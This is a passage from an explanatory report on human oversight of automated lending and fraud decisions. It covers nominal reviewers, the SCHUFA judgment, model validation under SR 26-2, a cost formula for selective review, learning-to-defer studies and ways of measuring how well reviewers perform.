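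The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, also leaves much to the discretion of the firms it supervises. Its AI guidelines call for controls that match each firm's risks and the scale and nature of its AI use, according to a MongoDB executive's opinion piece in The Business Times. A separate framework covers how firms can authorise and record AI agents' actions and pass them to a person for review.

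### A reviewer in name only

A law that applies only to fully automated decisions gives lenders a reason to add a reviewer who has no effect on the decision. In the earlier example, 5,000 half-hour reviews cost a lender 80,000 euros a year. Having someone glance at each application and sign it, at two minutes each, would cost about 5,300. If the signature were enough to avoid Article 22, the lender would save almost 75,000 euros, and refused applicants would lose their right under it to have someone reconsider their case. Part of the risk of a wrong decision would move from the lender to those applicants.

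Courts have made it harder for firms to avoid rules on automated decisions by adding token human review. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a credit score can itself count as an automated decision even if a bank employee reviews it, when the employee almost always follows the score. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court looked more closely at what human reviewers did when Uber deactivated drivers' accounts and found their involvement little more than symbolic. The UK and California have put similar tests into their rules.

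The EU's new consumer credit directive avoids much of the problem, because its right to human intervention applies even if a person also took part in the assessment. Member states must apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

The German interviews and the ECB's workshops both contain examples of nominal roles. Neither source shows that banks created these roles to avoid a legal duty, or how many applicants lost out as a result.

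Outsiders can also find it difficult to recognise a nominal reviewer, because someone who rarely overrides a very accurate model may be doing the job well. The time available for each decision is better evidence. An employee who signs off 300 recommendations in a 7.5-hour day has 90 seconds for each, which is enough to spot a missing field but not to ring the applicant.

### Who answers for a bought-in score

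Neither company could or would tell OQ why she had been rated a bad risk. Schufa knew how it had calculated the score but said that the lender made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because, as the CJEU observed, lenders generally don't have that information. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could keep its method secret and the applicant could not get an explanation from either company.

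The judgment moves part of the responsibility back to the credit agency. The lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the agency, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that this extends Article 22 to service providers that generate a score for someone else's decision.

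But an agency can't easily tell whether it has made a decision, because that depends on how heavily each lender relies on the score. It could ask lenders to promise in their contracts not to rely on it heavily. A lender that promised this but still refused almost everyone with a low score would need evidence that it was keeping its promise, and a nominal reviewer would be the cheapest way to provide it.

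Human intervention also works less well when two firms share the decision. An employee at the agency can remove someone else's debt from the applicant's record but has no reason to know about the applicant's severance pay. An employee at the lender can take the severance pay into account but can't change the score or see why it is low. The applicant may need help from both, but each has a reason to send the applicant to the other.

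The SCHUFA judgment is strong evidence that this gap existed in law, because it arose from a real refusal. It does not show how many people the gap affected, or whether applicants have received better explanations since.

US supervisors put more of the burden on the buyer. Under SR 26-2, a bank should understand a vendor's model, validate it and monitor its results, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank then cannot blame the vendor for a bad model, but it may be responsible for a model it cannot fully inspect.

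### When an old model stays in use

Banks usually validate a model before first using it, and they keep lending with the old one during validation. Suppose a lender makes 2,000 loans a month, and a new model would prevent four defaults a month by lowering the default rate from 3% to 2.8% without reducing the number of loans. If each default costs 6,000 euros, nine months of validation cost the lender 216,000 euros.

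Launching the model immediately could cost more than waiting. Suppose one new model in five has a hidden flaw that raises the default rate to 5%. The flaw would cause 40 extra defaults a month, a loss of 240,000 euros. On average, the lender gains about 173,000 euros by starting nine months early (four-fifths of 216,000) but loses 48,000 for each month a flaw would go unnoticed (one-fifth of 240,000). Waiting therefore costs less if a flaw takes longer than 3.6 months to show up. Defaults often take a year or more to appear, so validation is worth the delay in this example, as long as the validators can find the flaw.

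After a shock such as the pandemic, an old model may be more dangerous than a new one that has not been fully validated. SR 26-2 allows a bank with an urgent business need to use a model before validation is complete, provided that it pays more attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it closely.

This argument rests on incentives and invented numbers, not on a measured effect. The guidance doesn't give figures for how long validation takes or what the delay costs. A bank could measure the effect by running the new model on live applications during validation, without acting on its predictions, and then comparing those predictions with the outcomes of loans the old model approved. The comparison would miss applicants whom only the new model would have accepted.

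Strict validation can also push work towards tools that avoid it. SR 26-2 does not count fixed rules as models if no statistical or economic theory lies behind them, so a bank could escape the guidance by using crude if-then rules like those in the German study, even if a statistical model would predict better. A bank could also avoid validation without any bad intent. Legal 500 describes a hypothetical bank that buys software to organise borrowers' accounts. The software starts to flag problems and draft credit memos, staff come to rely on it, and eventually it affects risk ratings even though nobody has validated it for that purpose.

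### When loans move to other lenders

If rules make lending slower or more expensive for banks, borrowers may go elsewhere. This is the best measured of the four shifts, though only for other kinds of regulation. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) studied US mortgage lenders that take no deposits and face lighter regulation than banks. The share of new mortgages from these "shadow banks" nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

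Buchak and colleagues compared parts of the country where banks faced larger and smaller increases in regulatory burden, such as higher capital requirements and more lawsuits over mortgages. Banks cut back more where the burden grew more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the mortgage market, the researchers attributed about 60% of the shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) found a similar shift in US corporate loans, where banks short of capital held fewer loans and other lenders stepped in.

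Human review is a much smaller burden than a capital requirement, so we can't use these results to estimate how many borrowers would leave because of it. Its main effect might come from slowing loan decisions. Buchak and colleagues found that online shadow banks charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more interest than other lenders, apparently because some borrowers were willing to pay for convenience. A bank whose reviews take days could lose such borrowers even if its loans were cheaper.

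Whether protection falls when a loan moves from a bank to another lender depends on the rule. Article 22 and the AI Act apply to banks and other lenders alike, so a German consumer who switches to an online lender keeps those rights. SR 26-2 covers only banking organisations and is aimed at large ones. In the US, a loan can therefore move from a bank whose experts challenge its models to a lender that supervisors don't expect to have such experts. But banks may depart from the guidance without criticism, so it gives them little reason to stop lending, and a smaller lender may have good controls of its own.

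### The case for hearing the applicant

The strongest reason for these rules is that an applicant may know something the lender doesn't. OQ believed some of Schufa's entries about her were wrong. A more accurate model would not help someone whose file contains another person's debt, but an employee who can listen, check the entry and correct it might. Letting applicants contest decisions is also cheaper than having a person read every application, because only those who think something went wrong do so.

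*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal analysis of the AI Act, adds that people can show empathy and take individual circumstances into account. In its example, a teacher talks to a struggling student and discovers an undiagnosed learning disability. A loan officer might similarly learn that an applicant missed payments while in hospital. A model could use this information if the lender recorded it, but the applicant first needs a way to tell someone.

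They also argue that human oversight makes it easier to hold someone to account, since an AI system has no legal personality and can't compensate a victim. This argument is less persuasive for loans, because applicants can already complain about the lender or sue it, whether or not an employee signed the refusal. Naming an employee on the file may only shift blame to a junior reviewer. Human review can still help applicants, because a reviewer who understood the case can explain which facts mattered and admit if one of them was wrong.

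The argument that reviewers will correct biased models is weaker still, because professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not prevent discrimination. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that overseers may trust the system too much or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They conclude that the AI Act only partly supports the aims they describe, in part because of how it divides oversight between makers and users of AI and because it doesn't address how long oversight should last.

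The share of appealed refusals that lenders reverse is easy to misread as a measure of whether the right to human review works. If a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 20 appeal and eight succeed, the reversal rate is 40%, but the appeals changed only 0.8% of the refusals. Many of the 980 who did not appeal might have won, or hardly any, because people with new facts to offer are more likely to appeal. A low reversal rate could mean that the original decisions were sound or that reviewers simply confirm them.

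In the US mortgage data, lenders approved about 40% of the applications that the automated systems had not accepted. This is close to a reversal rate for a whole group of applicants, because they didn't have to appeal and the figure doesn't depend on who was confident enough to complain. But the lenders expected to look further at such cases, so the figure doesn't show that 40% of consumers refused by an automated lender would win an appeal.

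The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service publishes the share of complaints it upholds for each type of product. These figures need similar care because many complaints about credit come from people who received a loan they couldn't afford. When the ombudsman upholds one of those, it has found that the lender should have refused the loan. A lender that wants to learn from its own appeals would need to record what new fact changed the decision and whether the borrower later repaid.

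## How to decide which cases a person should review

A lender can estimate which reviews are worth their cost if it records why reviewers changed decisions and how the loans turned out. It has to weigh the mistakes reviewers correct against those they introduce, then subtract the cost of the review and the delay it causes.

### The net value of one review

Suppose a model has decided a case and the lender could have a person check it. The decision is wrong if the model approved a borrower who will default or refused one who would have repaid. Let p be the probability that it is wrong. The reviewer corrects a wrong decision with probability h, which saves a loss of L, and overturns a right one with probability f, which causes a loss of M. If the reviewer leaves the decision alone, the outcome is the same as without a review. Every review also costs c in staff time and d in delay, so its average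 value is:

V = p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·M − c − d

In an invented example, a lender reviews loans that its model has approved. A default costs the lender 2,000 euros (L), and refusing a good borrower costs it 1,000 euros in lost profit (M). Reviewers catch 40% of the wrong approvals (h = 0.4) and overturn 4% of the right ones (f = 0.04). Each review costs 30 euros in staff time and 10 euros in delay.

| Average per case, in euros | 5% of approvals wrong | 20% of approvals wrong |
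|---|---|---|
| Saved by correcting mistakes | 40 | 160 |
| Lost by overturning right decisions | −38 | −32 |
| Cost of review and delay | −40 | −40 |
| Net value (V) | −38 | +88 |

Setting V to zero gives the break-even point:

p = (f·M + c + d) / (h·L + f·M) = 80 / 840, or about 9.5%

At p = 5%, even a free and instant review would gain only 2 euros, because reviewers would lose almost as much by overturning right decisions as they would gain by correcting wrong ones. Small changes in f matter a lot when most decisions are right. If reviewers overturned 8% of right decisions instead of 4%, the break-even point would rise to 13.6%.

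In practice, h, f and d vary. Reviewers who rarely see a mistake may read less carefully, so h can fall along with p. Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full load, so the lender should calculate d for the number of cases it plans to refer.

The value of review also depends on the type of fraud. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of the fraudulent payments they review when a criminal has taken over an account, but only 55% when a fraudster has persuaded the customer to pay. Account takeovers leave traces in the device data, whereas scam victims authorise the payment themselves. The simulator also assumes that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the legitimate payments they review. With the losses and costs from the example above, review would break even at a fraud probability of 4.0% for takeovers and 6.2% for scams. Nobody has measured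 these catch rates, so the example shows only why a bank should estimate h separately for each type of fraud.

### Whose losses count

So far the example includes only the lender's losses. Suppose a good borrower who is refused loses 1,500 euros by borrowing elsewhere at a higher price, a borrower who defaults loses 500 euros through fees and a damaged credit record, and the wait costs each applicant 15 euros. A false rejection and a false approval now each cost 2,500 euros in total.

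The effect depends on whether the model approved or refused the loan. If it approved the loan, the model's possible mistake is a false approval, and a reviewer who overrules it risks a false rejection. If it refused the loan, the two possible mistakes are reversed, so L and M swap.

| | Break-even p, lender's losses only | Break-even p, applicant's losses included |
|---|---|---|
| Model approved the loan | 9.5% | 14.1% |
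| Model refused the loan | 25.0% | 14.1% |

Counting the applicant's losses gives the lender more reason to review refusals and less reason to review approvals. (The two figures on the right are equal only because the invented totals are equal.) Second-approval rules direct review towards approvals instead, since they check loans that someone wants to grant.

For refusals just below a cut-off, p is usually far above the break-even point, because most of these applicants would have repaid. The value of review then depends on how well the reviewer can distinguish them from those who would have defaulted. The lender in the earlier example earns 900 euros on a good loan, loses 6,000 on a default and refuses applicants with a 15% risk of default. If a reviewer approves 40% of the good borrowers and 4% of the bad ones, the lender gains 230 euros per case, after 40 euros of review costs. If the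 reviewer approves the same share of good borrowers but 30% of the bad ones, the lender loses 4 euros per case.

### Uncertainty, stakes and reversibility

Selective review means sending only some cases to a person, chosen by a stated rule. A common rule picks the cases in which the model is least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* measures this with entropy:

H = −q·log₂(q) − (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

Here q is the predicted probability of default. The entropy H is 0 when q is 0% or 100%, and 1 when q is 50%. A lender that refers every case with H of at least 0.8 sends reviewers the applicants whose predicted default risk is between about 24% and 76%.

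It would be better to choose cases for review by how close an applicant's default risk is to the lender's own cut-off than by the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is highest at a default risk of 50%, but a lender that breaks even at 13% would refuse nearly all applicants near 50% anyway. An applicant at 13% is the closest call but has an entropy of only 0.56 bits, so a rule that selects high-entropy cases would not send that applicant to a reviewer. New information is worth most in close calls, but the model's uncertainty does not show that the reviewer has any new information.

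Referring cases to a person when the model is uncertain can also treat groups unequally. Models often have less data on under-represented groups, so applicants from those groups are more likely to be referred and face a slower decision that depends on which loan officer they get. A model can also be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated for one group. In that case, the lender should fix the model instead of sending the group to reviewers.

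*Unequal Uncertainty* compares hiding an uncertain prediction from the reviewer with showing it under a warning flag. The researchers argue that the flag is easier to defend under UK equality law, but they don't know whether it improves decisions. Some evidence on hiding predictions comes from medicine. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians randomly received an AI that either showed its inaccurate predictions or replaced them with a notice that it was abstaining. Hiding the predictions reduced the harm they caused overall but increased false negatives, so a lender that tries either design should count false approvals and false rejections separately.

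Another rule sends large loans to a person. A larger loan increases both the losses that reviewers prevent and the losses they cause, so its size justifies a review only if reviewers prevent more losses than they cause. If L and M are both ten times as large as in the first example, V at p = 20% rises from 88 to 1,240 euros. At p = 5% it rises only from −38 to −20, and at p = 4% it falls from −46 to −104.

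A lender that tracks only the number of mistakes can overlook how much money they involve. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) used two days of European card payments to test a system that automates fraud decisions. Among the payments the system approved automatically, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments.

Advance review is also worth less when someone can undo a mistake later. Suppose the lender can reverse half of its model's wrong decisions within days, so that each of these costs 200 euros instead of 2,000. The average loss falls to 1,100 euros, and the value of an advance review at p = 20% falls from 88 euros to 16. A good appeals process can therefore replace some advance review, but not when a buyer has lost a house or a fraudster has moved the money. A lender can also make its own decisions easier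 to reverse, for example by starting with a low credit limit and raising it as the borrower repays.

Some reviews with a negative V may still be worthwhile if they keep trained staff available for a shock like the pandemic.

### Algorithms that learn which cases to defer

A rule based on uncertainty or loan size does not account for who will do the review. "Learning to defer" methods predict, for each case, whether the model or a particular person is more likely to be right.

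When staff time is short, a case shouldn't always go to the person most likely to decide it correctly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a fraud analyst who is better than the rest of the team at everything and should therefore take only the hardest cases. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on case A and 60% on case B, while an analyst has 95% and 80%. If the analyst has time for only one, it should be B, where review raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points instead of five. Reviews should also be ranked by their value per minute, so a 20-minute review worth 60 euros should come before an hour-long one worth 90.

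Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a method of this kind for detecting fraudulent applications to open a bank account. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another uses past decisions to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A program then assigns the whole batch of applications at once to minimize the expected cost of mistakes without giving anyone more cases than they can handle.

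They tested it with nine simulated analysts on artificial applications modelled on real ones. Across six scenarios, which varied the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two errors, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4%. The table shows the two scenarios with the middle cost ratio, where a missed fraud counts as 1 and a wrongly refused applicant as 0.057.

| Cost of mistakes per 100 alerts | Fewer alerts | More alerts |
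|---|---|---|
| Refuse every flagged application | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Model decides alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and model get cases at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier deferral method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| New method | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The researchers designed the simulated analysts to do better on average than refusing everything, so the analysts' advantage over the model isn't evidence about real staff. The comparison of assignment methods is more informative. With fewer alerts, the new method cost 15% less than random assignment with the same analysts. It was significantly better than both random assignment and the earlier method in five of the six scenarios. The result was inconclusive in the sixth, where a missed fraud cost about 88 times as much as a wrong refusal.

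Seven of the eight researchers worked at the software company Feedzai. They simulated the analysts because suitable data are scarce. Alves (2023) noted in *FiFAR* that no public dataset existed for testing learning to defer on financial fraud. A bank would need to try the method with its own staff before relying on the 8.4%.

Matching cases to analysts by skill can also distort performance reviews. If the best analyst gets all the hardest cases, that analyst's error rate will rise. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide fresh data for the system.

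### Measuring reviewers when refused applicants leave no record

All of these methods need estimates of p, h and f, but a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 applications the model refused and approve 100, of which 90 are repaid and ten default. If a good loan earns 1,000 euros, a default costs 2,000 and each review costs 40, including the cost of delay, the reviewers have made the lender a net gain of 30,000 euros.

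Whether the reviewers showed any skill depends on how many of the 900 applicants who remain refused would have repaid. If 500 of the original 1,000 would have repaid, the reviewers approved 18% of the good borrowers and 2% of the bad ones. If 900 would have repaid, they approved 10% of each, and the lender could have done as well by approving 100 applicants at random, without spending 40,000 euros on review. Loans that the model approves and a reviewer refuses are even harder to assess, because the lender never finds out whether any of them would have been repaid.

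Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that testing credit algorithms only on approved applicants misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes the usual remedy, reject inference, which reweights or extrapolates from the data lenders have. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the people who made the decisions may have seen information missing from the data. If so, refused applicants can differ from approved ones with identical records.

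*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops the idea that differences between reviewers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a lender assigns applications to loan officers at random. Out of every 100, a strict officer approves 60, of which three default, and a lenient one approves 70, of which five default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the ten extra loans include two defaults, so the strict officer is refusing some applicants with a default risk of about 20%. This comparison costs the lender nothing extra, but it reveals little about applicants whom both officers refuse.

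A lender can learn about those by approving a few at random. If 15% of a group would default, the earlier lender would lose an average of 135 euros per loan. Approving 200 would therefore cost it 27,000 euros and give an estimate of the default rate to within about five percentage points. Defaults hurt borrowers too, so the lender should limit random approvals to small loans that applicants can probably afford.

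Randomly choosing which cases get a review is a cheaper way to find out whether review helps. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show why this kind of comparison works even when many outcomes are missing. Suppose a lender randomly splits 2,000 applications into two equal groups and reviews only one of them:

| | With review | Without review |
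|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 560 | 540 |
| Approved and defaulted | 40 | 50 |

Let G be the number of applicants in each group who would repay a loan. The lender doesn't know G, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. With review, the lender wrongly refuses G − 560 people and wrongly approves 40, for a total of G − 520 mistakes. Without review, the total is G − 490. The lender therefore makes 30 fewer mistakes with review, whatever G is.

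Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning in a trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided every case and received an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of about 1,900 hearings. The recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Because the algorithm never decided alone, the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done, but from that range they concluded that it tended to do worse than the judge.

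The method assumes that the process affects outcomes only through the decision. This assumption fails if reviewers also change interest rates or loan amounts, because those terms can affect whether a borrower repays.

Random checks take staff time, but they can save it by showing which decisions are safe to automate. Deng simulated this with online payments. The system automated approvals only if random checks indicated that less than 2% of them were fraudulent. Analysts did the checks and handled the remaining payments.

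| Share of payments checked at random | Share of payments a person had to review, including checks |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Too few checks left the system without the evidence to automate more payments, while too many took up the analysts' time. The best rate of checking depended on the data. Deng also assumed that each check reveals the truth after a few days, but a loan can take a year or more to default.

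Deng proves that no amount of past checking can guarantee the current error rate unless the bank assumes some limit on how fast that rate changes. For the online payments, when he allowed for a drift of 0.05 percentage points a day, the share the system could automate fell from 84% to 5%.

In a blind second decision, another person judges the file without seeing the first decision or the model's output. This tests whether reviewers are consistent. A high agreement rate can be misleading if almost every case gets the same answer, because reviewers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been. If two reviewers agree on 92% of files but would have agreed on 84% by chance, kappa is (92 − 84) / (100 − 84) = 0.5. Even perfect agreement doesn't prove that both reviewers are right.

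To estimate how often a reviewer catches mistakes (h), the lender can plant test cases with known answers, such as a file from which it has removed a pension. If the reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted mistakes, h is about 0.4, though the true rate could be roughly 0.26 to 0.54. The lender can also mix in sound files to estimate how often the reviewer wrongly flags them (f). Real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones, and staff who suspect a test may read more carefully than usual.

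### Cheaper forms of review

A lender can also make review worthwhile by reducing its cost. These invented figures compare the staff time needed for 1,000 applications:

| Form of review | Staff hours | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read every file for 30 minutes | 500 | Facts that nobody asked for |
| Read the 10% closest to the cut-off | 50 | Cases the model gets clearly wrong |
| Hear 20 appeals for an hour each | 20 | False approvals, and applicants who don't appeal |
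| Check one flagged discrepancy in 200 files for five minutes each | 17 | Facts missing from the documents |

AI can help find the discrepancies. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on lawsuits by companies that had bought unpaid debts. When the person sued doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment without hearing their side. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond, and court lawyers spend an average of four minutes checking more than a dozen legal requirements in each case.

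The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. In 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected first.

Their assistant uses a language model to search the case papers, which average about 55 pages. It recommends an answer on whether the papers meet each requirement and links to the relevant quotations, so that a person can check the evidence quickly. To test the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Three other reviewers had judged each case independently, and their majority view served as the correct answer.

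Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They made 62% fewer mistakes about the balance of the debt and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment, both of which take searching through many pages to find. They also wrongly rejected 9% of the cases without a serious defect, compared with 18% for students without it.

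This last improvement could matter more to a lender than the time saved. In the first example, cutting the staff cost by a quarter lowers the break-even point from 9.5% to about 8.6%. Halving f as well lowers it to about 6.4%.

It is less clear how much the students added. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were about 88% accurate, the assistant alone 93% and the two together 94%. The difference between the assistant alone and the two together was not statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that they would probably have avoided without it.

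The students were also new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case. Experienced court staff might benefit less, or more if they have less time. There were few serious defects, so the results on those are uncertain. For lenders, the study is most useful as evidence about checking facts, such as whether a payslip matches the income on a form. It doesn't show that an assistant would help anyone judge whether a borrower will repay.

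In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefits in states that need to bring their payment errors below 6%. In the typical state, choosing files by a risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags showing reviewers which specific discrepancies to check.

Much of that gap follows from his assumptions. He assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects 80% of real errors, while searching one part of a file takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Nobody has yet shown that AI can find these errors reliably. Fewer states fell below 6% with flags alone than with risk scores, because he assumed that AI can't detect income that applicants never reported. A bank's software would likewise miss a severance payment that its form doesn't ask about.

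### Whether a right to be heard can have a price

One moral objection to this approach is that a refused applicant may deserve a hearing, and an answer from someone responsible for the decision, even if neither is likely to change the result. The formula also relies on a probability from other people's records, while the point of a hearing is to let applicants show that they are different. And it could steer reviewers away from poorer customers, because a wrong refusal of a 500-euro loan counts as a small loss even if the applicant needed the money to repair the car they drive to work.

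The usual reply is that hearings take staff time whether or not anyone puts a price on it. Someone has to decide how long a hearing lasts and how much training the staff get, and other applicants wait while hearings are held. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of reasoning for public benefits in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, the likely value of extra safeguards and the cost to the government. It allowed officials to stop disability payments before a full hearing, partly because anyone who won later would get the missed payments back. A refused borrower who later wins a review has no guarantee of recovering what they lost by waiting.

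The reply is convincing against a right to have a person read every application, which could take 500 hours per 1,000 applicants, but weak against a right to a hearing on request. If 20 out of 1,000 refused applicants appeal and each hearing takes an hour at 32 euros, the cost is 64 cents per refusal. A lender can grant every such request without calculating V, then use the formula for any reviews it chooses to add. It should also count the effect of a refusal on the applicant's life, not just the size of the loan.

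The right to a responsible decision-maker is harder to satisfy at low cost. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm, including harm to fundamental rights, less likely or less severe. They warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. An applicant therefore needs to be able to reach someone who can change the decision, and someone at the bank must be able to change the rule behind it.

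If planted test cases show that reviewers almost never correct a mistake, the lender should drop the reviews it added by choice. If the tests show the same problem in appeals, the lender should keep the hearings but give the staff who run them more time, information or authority.
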